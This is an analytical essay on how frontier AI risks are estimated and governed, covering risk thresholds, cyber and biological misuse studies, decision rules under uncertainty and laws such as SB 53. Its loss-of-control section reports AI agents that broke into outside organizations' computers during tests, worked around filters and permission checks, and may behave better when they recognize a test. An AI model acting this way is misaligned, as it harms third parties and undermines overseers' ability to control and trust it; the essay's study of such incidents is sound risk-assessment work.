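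The new policy limits how Anthropic can use the argument. If Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. Williams and Freund see this as a way for the company to signal that the risk across the industry has become too high.

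OpenAI's clause may change too. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but in August Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it.

### How small increases add up

A company that compares each model with the previous one can miss a large change. If each of ten releases carries 10% more risk than the last, the risk after the tenth is

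1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times the original. Suppose it started as a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster. Nobody reviewing one release would see more than a 10% rise, but by the end the chance would be about 0.26%. A fixed limit of 0.2% would have stopped the eighth release.

Even honest testing may miss the trend. If a test can't reliably detect an increase smaller than 15%, each release can be found to cause "no measurable increase". Several companies can also produce the same drift together without any of them releasing often. If five companies each release two models a year, and compare each model with the riskiest one already available, they make ten releases a year. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up, and cite a warning about "risk creep" from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

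Comparing every release with a fixed baseline, such as the models of 2023, would expose the drift, since the tenth release would show a rise of about 160%. But fewer errors would cancel. The number of criminals and the state of hospital security hardly change between two releases a few months apart, so errors in estimating them cancel. Both may have changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, and assessors have to estimate what attacks would look like today if nobody had anything better than a 2023 model. An organization can reduce both problems by comparing each model with its predecessor and with a fixed baseline.

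Comparison can also reduce risk. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which forbids a new system to be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If each new system were 10% safer than the last, ten of them would reduce the risk to about 35% of its starting level. GAMAB compares a new system with the best existing practice, whereas the clauses in the AI frameworks let a company compare itself with a competitor that has done worse.

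### What needs an absolute figure

A comparison can't show whether a risk is within a fixed limit. An aircraft that has a catastrophic failure once in 250 million flight hours is twice as safe as one that fails once in 125 million, but its failure rate is still four times the US aviation limit of one in a billion. At that limit, an aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would have about a 1-in-13,000 chance of such a failure.

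The harm a risk limit allows depends on its unit as well as its number. The aviation limit applies to each flight hour, so it allows more accidents as people fly more. Similarly, a limit per chatbot conversation would let total harm grow with the number of users. Koessler and colleagues consider a yearly limit for AI because it would suit companies' planning, but note that it could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

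Other industries offer no obvious number to copy. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators' limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. An activity with a one-in-100-million yearly chance of such an accident would be acceptable under the British limit for transporting dangerous substances but unacceptable under a Swiss one for fixed installations and tunnels.

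Weighing a risk against a benefit also requires an absolute estimate. Suppose the filter costs the developer $5 million a year in engineering and lost customers. It halves the damage, but half of the total could be less than $1 million or more than $500 million. The best guess of $20 million favors the filter, but the developer has to defend that guess to justify the choice. Shipping regulators have calculated how much benefit outweighs one expected death, using a ratio derived from aviation and measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

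### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI proposed a way to use absolute estimates without relying on them too heavily. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, for instance how much its model may raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. It would then map how a model's abilities could lead to that harm and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. The company would test whether each new model has reached the threshold, which is much easier than estimating the risk afresh.

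They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for release decisions. If an estimate exceeds the risk limit, the company might still have to run another set of tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. But the estimate should only inform the decision, because there is little data on past incidents and experts' judgments are unreliable.

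Under the proposal, the company chooses the acceptable level of risk before it knows what its model can do. It therefore can't see a high estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable, as it could if it estimated the risk only at release. The company still has a reason to produce a low estimate, so Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about separate stages, such as obtaining a biological agent and releasing it, so that nobody estimates the total risk.

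The indirect route doesn't remove the errors, though. If ten times as many people want to make a weapon as the company assumed, a model just below the threshold could carry ten times the acceptable risk and still pass every test. That mistake would affect every model until somebody revised the threshold. Koessler and colleagues would keep using risk estimates alongside the thresholds, partly to catch such mistakes.

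### What has changed since 2024

Researchers have improved the estimates. But even Murray and colleagues, whose cyberattack models are among the most detailed, don't yet consider their exact figures fit for decisions, so the reliable estimates that Koessler and colleagues were waiting for do not yet exist. Touzet and colleagues' proposal for approving AI systems goes further than Koessler and colleagues' 2024 proposal, because it would use such estimates directly in the decision.

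Companies have adopted only part of the 2024 proposal. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers still mostly define acceptable risk through capability thresholds. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks but found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or linking capabilities to them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the frameworks differ in how they define thresholds and in how much margin they leave below them. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to derive each threshold from a limit on risk. Outsiders can see that Anthropic has tightened its threshold for novel weapons, but without such a limit they can't tell whether the new threshold is strict enough.

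## Which frontier AI risks can be given numbers

A company can derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk only if someone can estimate the risk, and some risks are much easier to estimate than others. Caputo and colleagues call for criteria for deciding whether to assess a risk in numbers or in words. Their reasons for thinking that numbers suit cyberattacks suggest some of those criteria.

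### Conditions for an estimate

An estimator has to describe a scenario, including who does what and how the harm follows, so that it is clear which event the probability refers to. The base rate, meaning how often such harm already happens, gives her a starting point. If smaller harms of the same kind occur early and often enough to count, she can use them to correct a bad estimate before a disaster happens. Past cases help only if the mechanism behind them is stable, so that next year's attacks resemble last year's. Without an agreed unit of harm, she can estimate how often something will happen but not how much damage it will do.

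The main frontier AI risks meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Risk | Scenario | Base rate | Smaller harms to count | Stable mechanism | Unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Yes | Yes, within a tenfold range | Many | Partly | Dollars |
| Biological misuse | Yes | Almost no cases | Almost none | Partly | Deaths |
| Automated AI research | Only in outline | None | None, though progress is measurable | No | None |
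| Loss of control | Only in outline | None | Unauthorized actions, mostly in tests | No | Deaths, for the worst outcomes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Only for fraud | Only for fraud | Partly | Dollars, for fraud |
| Diffuse social harm | Rarely a single event | Disputed | Some, with many causes | No | Rarely |

Adding up the entries would be as meaningless as adding matrix scores, because the conditions serve different purposes. An estimator without a base rate must rely on judgment that nobody can check against events, and expected harm can't be estimated at all without a unit.

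### Cyber misuse

Criminals attack computers millions of times a year and victims already report many attacks, so cyber misuse meets the conditions best. Caputo and colleagues also expect the harm to grow gradually, because attackers with AI will break into weak systems before well-defended ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to steal data from 17 organizations in a month and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. By November of that year, Anthropic had reported a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Investigators can count such cases, but because methods changed within a year, the earlier counts are a weaker guide to the later ones.

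Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to express the developers' differing cyber thresholds in a common unit, expected harm. Like SaferAI, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success (N × P × h). They add up the results for ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the compromise of a whole country's systems. They estimate how much harm AI would add, and adjust that estimate for how widely a developer releases its model.

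The baseline for cybercrime losses without AI is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures for global security spending. People who complained to the FBI in 2024 reported losses of only $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the baseline, which is why Anterola and colleagues treat reported crime as a lower bound.

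The rest of the calculation relies on guesses, as its authors say. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, and their figures for how well each form of release keeps criminals out are not based on measurements. The results below are for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Form of release | Added yearly harm, $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
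|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access through the developer | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

Only $18 billion of the $67.9 billion, the part from AI-assisted attacks on large companies, depends on the model's measured hacking ability. Anterola and colleagues gave these attacks a 60% success rate because Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Nearly all the rest comes from simpler crimes such as phishing, and the total would still be $49.9 billion if the model had failed every attempt. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied the chances of success at each stage of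 the network attack, they got 8.4%. They report the discrepancy but don't resolve it. A rate of 8.4% would reduce the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

Other guesses matter even more. The calculation applies AI's higher success rates only to the extra attempts, so it assumes that criminals who were already active gain nothing. If they improved too, the same figures would add about $164 billion a year. Better defenses could lower the total, so Anterola and colleagues cut the damage that AI adds through simpler crimes by up to 75%, which leaves $30.7 billion. But better defenses would also stop attacks that don't involve AI. A 14% cut in the $500 billion baseline would cancel the $67.9 billion, so the calculation doesn't establish whether AI makes cybercrime worse overall.

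Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about public access, which they estimate adds more than $1 billion a year at every baseline in the table. With the $500 billion baseline, that conclusion would hold even if their estimate were 67 times too high. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of that baseline, so almost any popular tool that criminals find slightly useful might exceed it. They took the $1 billion figure from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year of small thefts, and they warn readers about the mismatch.

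They don't base their proposed threshold on the dollar figures either. It would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget. A shared test of this kind would have treated developers more evenly in April 2026. OpenAI added safeguards for GPT-5.5, which completed the attack twice in ten attempts, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview triggered no formal requirement because the company's policy had no cyber threshold.

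The rule needs a better statistical definition, however. Anterola and colleagues would apply it when the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the matter. But they specify the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so one lucky run is enough. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so two equally capable models could easily get opposite verdicts.

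### Biological misuse

Anterola and colleagues conclude that they can't yet set a numerical threshold for attacks with biological weapons, even though these are as easy to describe as cyberattacks and deaths are an obvious unit of harm. Successful, sophisticated attacks are so rare that the base rate is effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete chain of steps, and the death toll is hypothetical. Errors in estimates of ransomware damage will eventually show up in crime records, but no comparable record exists for biological attacks.

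Tests of AI models don't fill the gap, because they mostly measure knowledge and planning, while the hardest barriers are often physical skills and access to materials. Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts come closest to covering the whole chain of steps. Claude Opus 4 multiplied the scores of written protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that these small trials had no confidence intervals, so both the rise toward 2 and the later drop may be noise.

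In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) gives numbers for a narrow scenario in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six factors, including how many people have relevant training, how many of them would try, and how many people an epidemic would kill. Righetti then asks what would happen if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and helped them plan a workable attack.

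| | Without this help from AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers' median | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Righetti's yearly deaths | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The reviewers were six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records. They gave their estimates after reviewing the report, so their agreement with Righetti is weak confirmation. The death figures are medians, but an expected-harm calculation needs averages, which are higher. If the last range in the table follows a lognormal distribution, its average is about four times its median.

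It could take generations to learn from experience which estimate is right. A decade without such an epidemic is 98.5% likely if the yearly chance is 0.15%, and still 90% likely if it is 1%. But Righetti's model lists factors that researchers can study separately, and they can use experiments to study one of them, the share of people who could make a virus.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such an experiment in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly gave 77 people access to the leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four people in the AI group (5.2%)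 completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

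The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect on the core tasks. The researchers would have needed about 340 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10%. But the trial's results still count against the ten-point increase in Righetti's scenario, since the 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from roughly minus ten to plus seven points. The comparison is loose, because most participants were undergraduates and they tried to make a simpler virus than influenza. 6.6% of the people without AI succeeded, whereas Righetti assumed that about 1% of science graduates could make influenza.

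The result also becomes outdated quickly. Anthropic has since judged that a newer model could meaningfully help people with basic technical backgrounds make a known weapon. Laboratory trials also cannot measure how many people want to start an epidemic, and the risk would depend on that number even if every graduate had the skill.

### Automated AI research

AI that does AI research could speed up every other danger, but the harm has no precedent and could arise in more than one way. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the pace of AI progress rather than the harm. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and propose setting the threshold at progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months.

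They derived this from the companies' own rules. Anthropic's threshold involves doubling the rate of progress, which over a year produces one extra year's worth of progress. OpenAI's highest threshold involves progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several" means three, that also produces one extra year's worth, because the extra progress, at four times the 2024 rate, lasts a quarter of a year.

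Mythos Preview did not cross the proposed threshold. It scored 161 on a version of the index that Anthropic calculated, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. A company that kept up that rate would never cross the threshold, even though it would gain an extra year of progress beyond the earlier trend in a little over seven months. A rule based on total extra progress would catch both a short burst and a longer, slower acceleration.

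Even a perfect measure of the pace of progress would not measure risk. Faster progress could produce better medicines as well as better weapons, and no agreed formula converts a point on the index into deaths or financial losses. The pace can still serve as a warning. Anterola and colleagues argue that a sharp acceleration deserves extra safeguards whatever its cause, because defenses against other dangers would have less time to adapt.

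### Loss of control and the incidents of 2026

SaferAI's researchers, who estimated cyberattack risk step by step, say they are taking a much more qualitative approach to loss of control. Caputo and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently estimate how severe a loss of control would be, because the possible outcomes vary so much. An AI system that ignores its instructions might delete one company's files or, in the worst scenarios, kill everyone. Two assessors who agree on how often systems will escape control could still differ a millionfold in the harm they expect.

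Some cases came to light in 2026, when developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions, including breaking into the computers of real organizations during security tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also finds that, for AI risks in general, incident records (2026) show recurring real-world harm. Estimators want data on early, smaller harms like these, but calculating a frequency also requires the number of opportunities for such harms to occur.

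Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around filters or permission checks in under 0.01% of monitored responses. Because this is a rate, outsiders could use such figures to see whether minor violations become rarer from one model to the next, if Anthropic keeps its definition and monitoring the same.

It is harder to estimate a rate from break-ins during tests. In an invented example, agents break into three outside organizations in 100,000 test runs. If the break-ins are independent, chance alone gives a 90% interval of about 0.8 to 7.8 per 100,000 for the true rate. If one faulty test setup caused all three, as in the three cases Anthropic disclosed, they are closer to one independent event. Counting them as one gives an interval of about 0.05 to 4.7, whose upper end is about 90 times its lower end instead of about 10 times.

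The larger problem is that test runs differ from ordinary use. Applied to a billion everyday tasks, a rate of three per 100,000 would predict 30,000 break-ins. That is far too high, because testers had told the agents to hack something, which most users don't do, and had often switched off the usual safeguards. Other differences could make the test rate too low. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and a company may give its working agents passwords and weeks of unsupervised time that no tester would allow. An estimator can't simply multiply the rate by a correction factor without knowing whether the rate is too high or too low.

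The counts also depend on how hard people look. A company that starts searching old logs will find more incidents even if its models haven't changed, and a company that doesn't search will have nothing to disclose. Each new model may also fail in new ways, so a count for last year's models is a poor guide to next year's. Even an accurate rate of break-ins wouldn't be enough to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody knows what share of small failures could grow into a large one.

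Some figures from tests should transfer better. If developers run two models through the same tests, the ratio of their violations can show which one oversteps its limits more often. Auditors could also count human failures. If they checked 200 test environments that were supposed to have no route to outside computers and found that four had one, the failure rate for that barrier would be 2%, and an assessor could use that rate for one step of a scenario.

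### Manipulation and diffuse social harm

Researchers can measure persuasion in randomized trials, but harm is harder to measure because it also depends on how people were persuaded. Suppose a trial finds that talking to a chatbot changes the vote of 2% of its users, and a million people use it before an election. Most people would call the 20,000 changed votes a harm if the chatbot lied to the voters, but many would call them a benefit if it gave accurate information.

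Fraud is the exception. When a scammer uses AI to imitate a relative's voice and get money, the event is clear, the victim objects, and the loss is in dollars, so assessors can estimate that part of the risk the way they estimate other cybercrime.

Caputo and colleagues write that damage to the information environment and to fundamental rights seems "inherently qualitative". Such damage is hard to measure partly because people who never use a chatbot still read what its users post, so a country has no unaffected group to compare with the rest. The harm may also build up over years without any event that investigators could date. Even if researchers agreed that public trust had fallen by a tenth, they would have no accepted way to weigh that against deaths.

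Other social harms can be counted but are hard to attribute to AI. Officials can count lost jobs, but a firm that cuts staff after buying AI software may also have lost customers or faced higher interest rates. Jackson and colleagues leave job losses and algorithmic bias out of their research agenda for risk modeling, though they think some of its questions may apply to those harms too. Leaving such harms out of a calculation is reasonable if the assessor says so. Otherwise, readers may mistake a total that covers only cyberattacks and epidemics for the total risk from AI.

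### What to use when numbers fail

Caputo and colleagues propose that assessors estimate likelihood and harm in numbers where a risk resembles those that older industries already manage. Where the nature of a risk makes this impossible, assessors should use a core set of representative scenarios. The full scenario defines the highest tier, and partial versions of the harm define the lower ones. Where assessors can't construct scenarios either, they should use tiers based on what a system can do.

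For loss of control, the lower tier might be an agent that gets around its permissions, the middle tier might be an agent that copies itself to outside computers, and the highest tier might be a system that people can no longer shut down. The incidents of 2026 would have reached the lower tier, and an assessor could say so without estimating any probability. But if tiers depend on harm that has already happened, people are warned late. If a system moved from the lower tier to the highest within days, nobody would have time to add the safeguards for the middle one.

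The order ranks methods by how much they reveal about harm. Ranking them by whether others can check their claims gives a different order. Anterola and colleagues had dollar estimates for cyberattacks, yet they based their threshold on whether a model can complete a simulated attack, because outsiders can repeat that test. Capability tests also depend on scenarios more than the order suggests. For biological weapons, testers need a description of the steps of an attack to know which abilities to measure.

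Assessors can choose a method for each part of a risk instead of one method for a whole domain. For an engineered epidemic, they could report the measured effect of AI on laboratory work (1.4 times, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62) and use scenarios to describe how an attacker might avoid detection. They would have to label any estimate of how many people would attempt an attack as a judgment, since neither experiments nor the historical record can supply that number.

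## What decisions uncertain estimates can support

A rough judgment can be enough to act on, depending on where its range lies. In the earlier example, a $2 billion delay halves the chance of a $1 trillion loss, so it is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.4%. The table shows the delay's average gain or loss at each end of three possible ranges.

| Estimated chance of the loss | Net gain from delay at the low end | Net gain from delay at the high end | Choice |
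|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | $3 billion | $48 billion | Delay |
| 0.001% to 0.1% | −$1.995 billion | −$1.5 billion | Release |
| 0.1% to 1% | −$1.5 billion | $3 billion | Unsettled |

The range from 0.001% to 0.1% is enough to make the choice, even though it covers a factor of 100, because all of it is below the break-even point. The range from 0.1% to 1% covers only a factor of ten, but it includes the break-even point, so it isn't enough. A more precise estimate is worth getting for a given decision only if the current range includes the point where the decision changes.

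### When a range settles the choice

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe the general principle in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. One option dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in at least one case. Almost all researchers agree that people should discard dominated options first. If the chance of the loss is between 1% and 10%, delay dominates release, because it has the higher expected value at every probability in that range. Delay can still waste $2 billion, since the loss probably wouldn't have happened anyway.

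The break-even point is uncertain too, because it rises if competitors release similar models during the delay. If it rose to 2%, the range from 1% to 10% would include it. Ranges can also be too narrow, as the survey of NATO officials suggests, so a developer shouldn't rely on a range that barely excludes the break-even point.

Research is most valuable when the range of estimates extends both above and below the probability at which the decision would change. The study worth up to $860 million in the earlier example had value only because some of the possible probabilities were below 0.4%, so its result could have justified cancelling the delay. If the range were 1% to 10%, the same study would be worth nothing for this decision, though it might help a government considering a permanent ban.

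A study also has to be able to narrow the range. Dominitz and Manski write about gaps in evidence that more data of the same kind can't fill. If a third of households refuse to answer a survey, a survey ten times as large with the same refusal rate leaves the same gap. Similarly, asking another thousand researchers for their p(doom) would measure the average opinion more precisely without showing whose opinion is right. A laboratory trial or a record of how often safeguards fail would add a different kind of evidence.

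A developer that can't narrow its range can look for a cheaper precaution. If it found a way to halve the risk for $200 million, the break-even point would fall to 0.04%, below the whole range of 0.1% to 1%.

### Choosing when the range straddles the point

Dominitz and Manski say that once the dominated options are eliminated, there are several reasonable ways to choose among the rest, but no single best one. Four of these ways are common.

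| Rule | Example in AI |
|---|---|
| Act on the mean | A developer averages its experts' estimates of a sabotage risk and buys every safeguard that is worth its cost at that average |
| Act on a cautious upper value | A regulator approves a model only if the top of the developer's 90% interval for yearly deaths is below a limit |
| Choose what does tolerably across all plausible values | A developer releases a model to vetted customers first, because that is never far from the best choice |
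| Take precautions without a probability | A government requires tests for help with nerve agents before any release, however few people would misuse the model |

The main weakness of acting on the mean is that someone has to decide how likely each value in the range is. A developer that treats every value between 0.1% and 1% as equally likely gets a mean of 0.55% and delays. Another developer with the same evidence might treat each doubling as equally likely, so that the chance is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 0.2% as between 0.2% and 0.4%. It gets a mean of 0.39% and releases. Dominitz and Manski object to statisticians who assign such weights to missing survey data, because there is often "little credible basis" for choosing them.

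A developer that acts on a cautious upper value would treat the chance as 1% and delay. The developer then has a reason to run tests, since good evidence can bring the upper value down. But the rule gives priority to the dangers people understand least. Suppose assessors are confident that one danger has a 0.3% chance, and think that another could be anywhere from 0.0001% to 1%. A developer following the rule would spend money on the uncertain danger first, although the other is probably larger. Somebody also has to choose which percentile to use, and the 99th can be many times higher than the 90th.

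Choosing an option that does tolerably well in every case requires a measure of how badly each option can turn out. One such measure is regret, the gap between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved. Suppose the developer could instead release the model only to vetted customers for several months, which would cost $500 million and remove 30% of the risk. The figures show each option's expected gain compared with releasing on schedule.

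| Option | If the chance is 0.1% | If the chance is 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on schedule | $0 | $0 | $3 billion |
| Vetted customers first | −$0.2 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Full delay | −$1.5 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |

Releasing to vetted customers first is never more than $0.5 billion worse than the best option, so it is the choice under *minimax regret*, the rule that picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people confuse this rule with *maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst case. Here maximin would choose the full delay, because the worst case for every option is a 1% chance, at which the expected cost is $7 billion with the full delay, $7.5 billion with vetted customers first and $10 billion with release on schedule. *Modeling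 Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, finds that maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret less so.

Climate researchers have applied minimax regret to a problem much like AI risk, in which experts disagree about the model as well as its inputs. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 versions of a climate-economics model. The researchers averaged over the uncertain numbers within each version, but did not assume a consensus on how probable each version was. They then looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the versions, which, as the title indicates, favored faster cuts in emissions. AI assessors could similarly average over how often a filter fails, which they can test, and then compare policies by their maximum regret across rival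 accounts of how attackers will respond.

Minimax regret depends heavily on the ends of the range, which are usually the hardest part to defend. If the chance could be as high as 2%, the largest regret from starting with vetted customers rises to $2.5 billion, and the full delay becomes the better choice.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) recommends maximin for choosing precautions when nobody can state the odds. He argues that regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting for the costs and benefits to become easier to measure. But most precautions make the worst outcome less likely without ruling it out. The $1 trillion loss could still happen after the delay, and the developer would also have spent $2 billion, so someone who compared only the worst outcomes would release on schedule. Tokson avoids this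 by asking whether a precaution reduces the risk, and he limits the rule to a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. Both are judgments about probability expressed in words. Without them, the rule could forbid almost anything, including a pause that might let a less careful developer take the lead.

### Losses without a limit

Acting on the mean is also a problem when the possible loss is enormous. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists justifies belief because the reward is infinite. Some people count everyone who might ever be born among the victims of human extinction, which makes the loss almost unlimited.

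Suppose a $2 billion delay would halve the chance of extinction. If the loss is 8 billion lives valued at $10 million each, the delay is worth its cost when the chance of extinction without it is above one in 20 million. Counting 10 million billion future people as well lowers that threshold to one in 25 trillion. No evidence could show that the chance is below that, so the delay would pass this test whatever researchers found, as would almost any other precaution.

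People can also use the same arithmetic to argue against the delay. A one-in-a-trillion chance that the delay itself led to extinction, perhaps by helping a careless competitor, would count as an expected cost of $100 billion. The decision would then depend on which far-fetched possibilities people happened to think of.

A government could avoid this by capping the loss it counts or by ignoring scenarios less likely than, say, one in a million. Either limit would be arbitrary, and a company could get under the probability limit by splitting one risk into many unlikely scenarios.

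Narayanan and Kapoor extend their warning about Pascal's wager to a 1% chance of a catastrophe that threatens billions of lives, which they say would imply drastic measures such as stopping AI development. But 1% isn't tiny, and people insure their houses against less likely losses. If the 1% were well supported, drastic measures might be reasonable. Their objection here is to the evidence for the figure, and the comparison with Pascal adds little.

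### Whether a state may act on contested odds

When a government chooses one of these rules, it imposes the result on people who may reject the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor demand a justification on the principle that a state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They consider a justification especially important when a policy burdens people heavily and unevenly. A ban on publishing powerful models for anyone to download, for example, would require particular companies and researchers to make a sacrifice because of a speculative risk.

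Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He concedes that AI is more uncertain than any of these, and that officials might reasonably decide its uncertain benefits outweigh its uncertain harms. He claims only that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing.

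He is right about that, but Narayanan and Kapoor do favor policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. Those policies can be justified without estimating the probability of the risk. The dispute is about measures that would be a mistake if the risk were small.

Tokson's case for those measures relies partly on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. That doesn't match the 5% median from the 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, though his figure may come from a differently worded question. He also argues that people can estimate the risk by using precedents to assign a probability to each of three steps, then multiplying the probabilities. The precedents are the narrow tasks at which machines already outperform people, the AI systems that have behaved in ways their makers didn't want, and the species that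 humans have wiped out. These precedents are relevant, but they don't narrow the estimate much. If each step could reasonably have a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's principle also has a gap, because it requires the state to justify restricting a developer but not to justify letting the developer expose other people to danger. Someone who might die in an epidemic that a model helped start could also demand an explanation, and "the odds are unknown" would satisfy them no better than it would the developer.

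Officials can sometimes avoid the dispute by choosing measures that are worth their cost at every estimate people seriously defend. Suppose a required safety test costs $5 million and removes a tenth of the risk of the $1 trillion loss. The test is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 0.005%, so someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% should both accept it. They would disagree about the $2 billion delay. A legislature could still vote for the delay, but it would have to admit to choosing between contested estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would reject even the test, so officials still have to decide which estimates to take seriously.

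California has moved toward less costly regulation. Tokson supported SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, mainly requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. These requirements are easier to justify to a skeptic because disclosure costs far less than a ban.

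### What laws and companies accept

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a crime or cyberattack by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, or a system that evades control. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at 100 people. Neither version includes a probability.

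A risk threshold needs a probability as well as a harm figure. A yearly chance of one in ten of a $1 billion incident amounts to $100 million in expected damage, while a chance of one in 10 million amounts to $100. If a threshold refers only to a "material" risk of such an incident, that word is all that separates the two cases. A $5 million safeguard that halves the risk would be worth its cost if the chance is above 1%, but a developer that takes "material" to mean "above 10%" could ignore a risk of 2%.

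SB 53 leaves developers to define their own thresholds and gives them little reason to use numbers. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that published an honest range with its reasons should be safe, but a regulator would find it even harder to prove a rating of "low" false.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign to build a risk model from scenarios and then estimate the probability and severity of each harm. They may give the estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. "Moderate" is acceptable, and so is a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. The Code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains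 that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods for both steps. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the term and that specialists don't agree on what it means. Companies must also decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, but there is no way to add up several ratings of "moderate".

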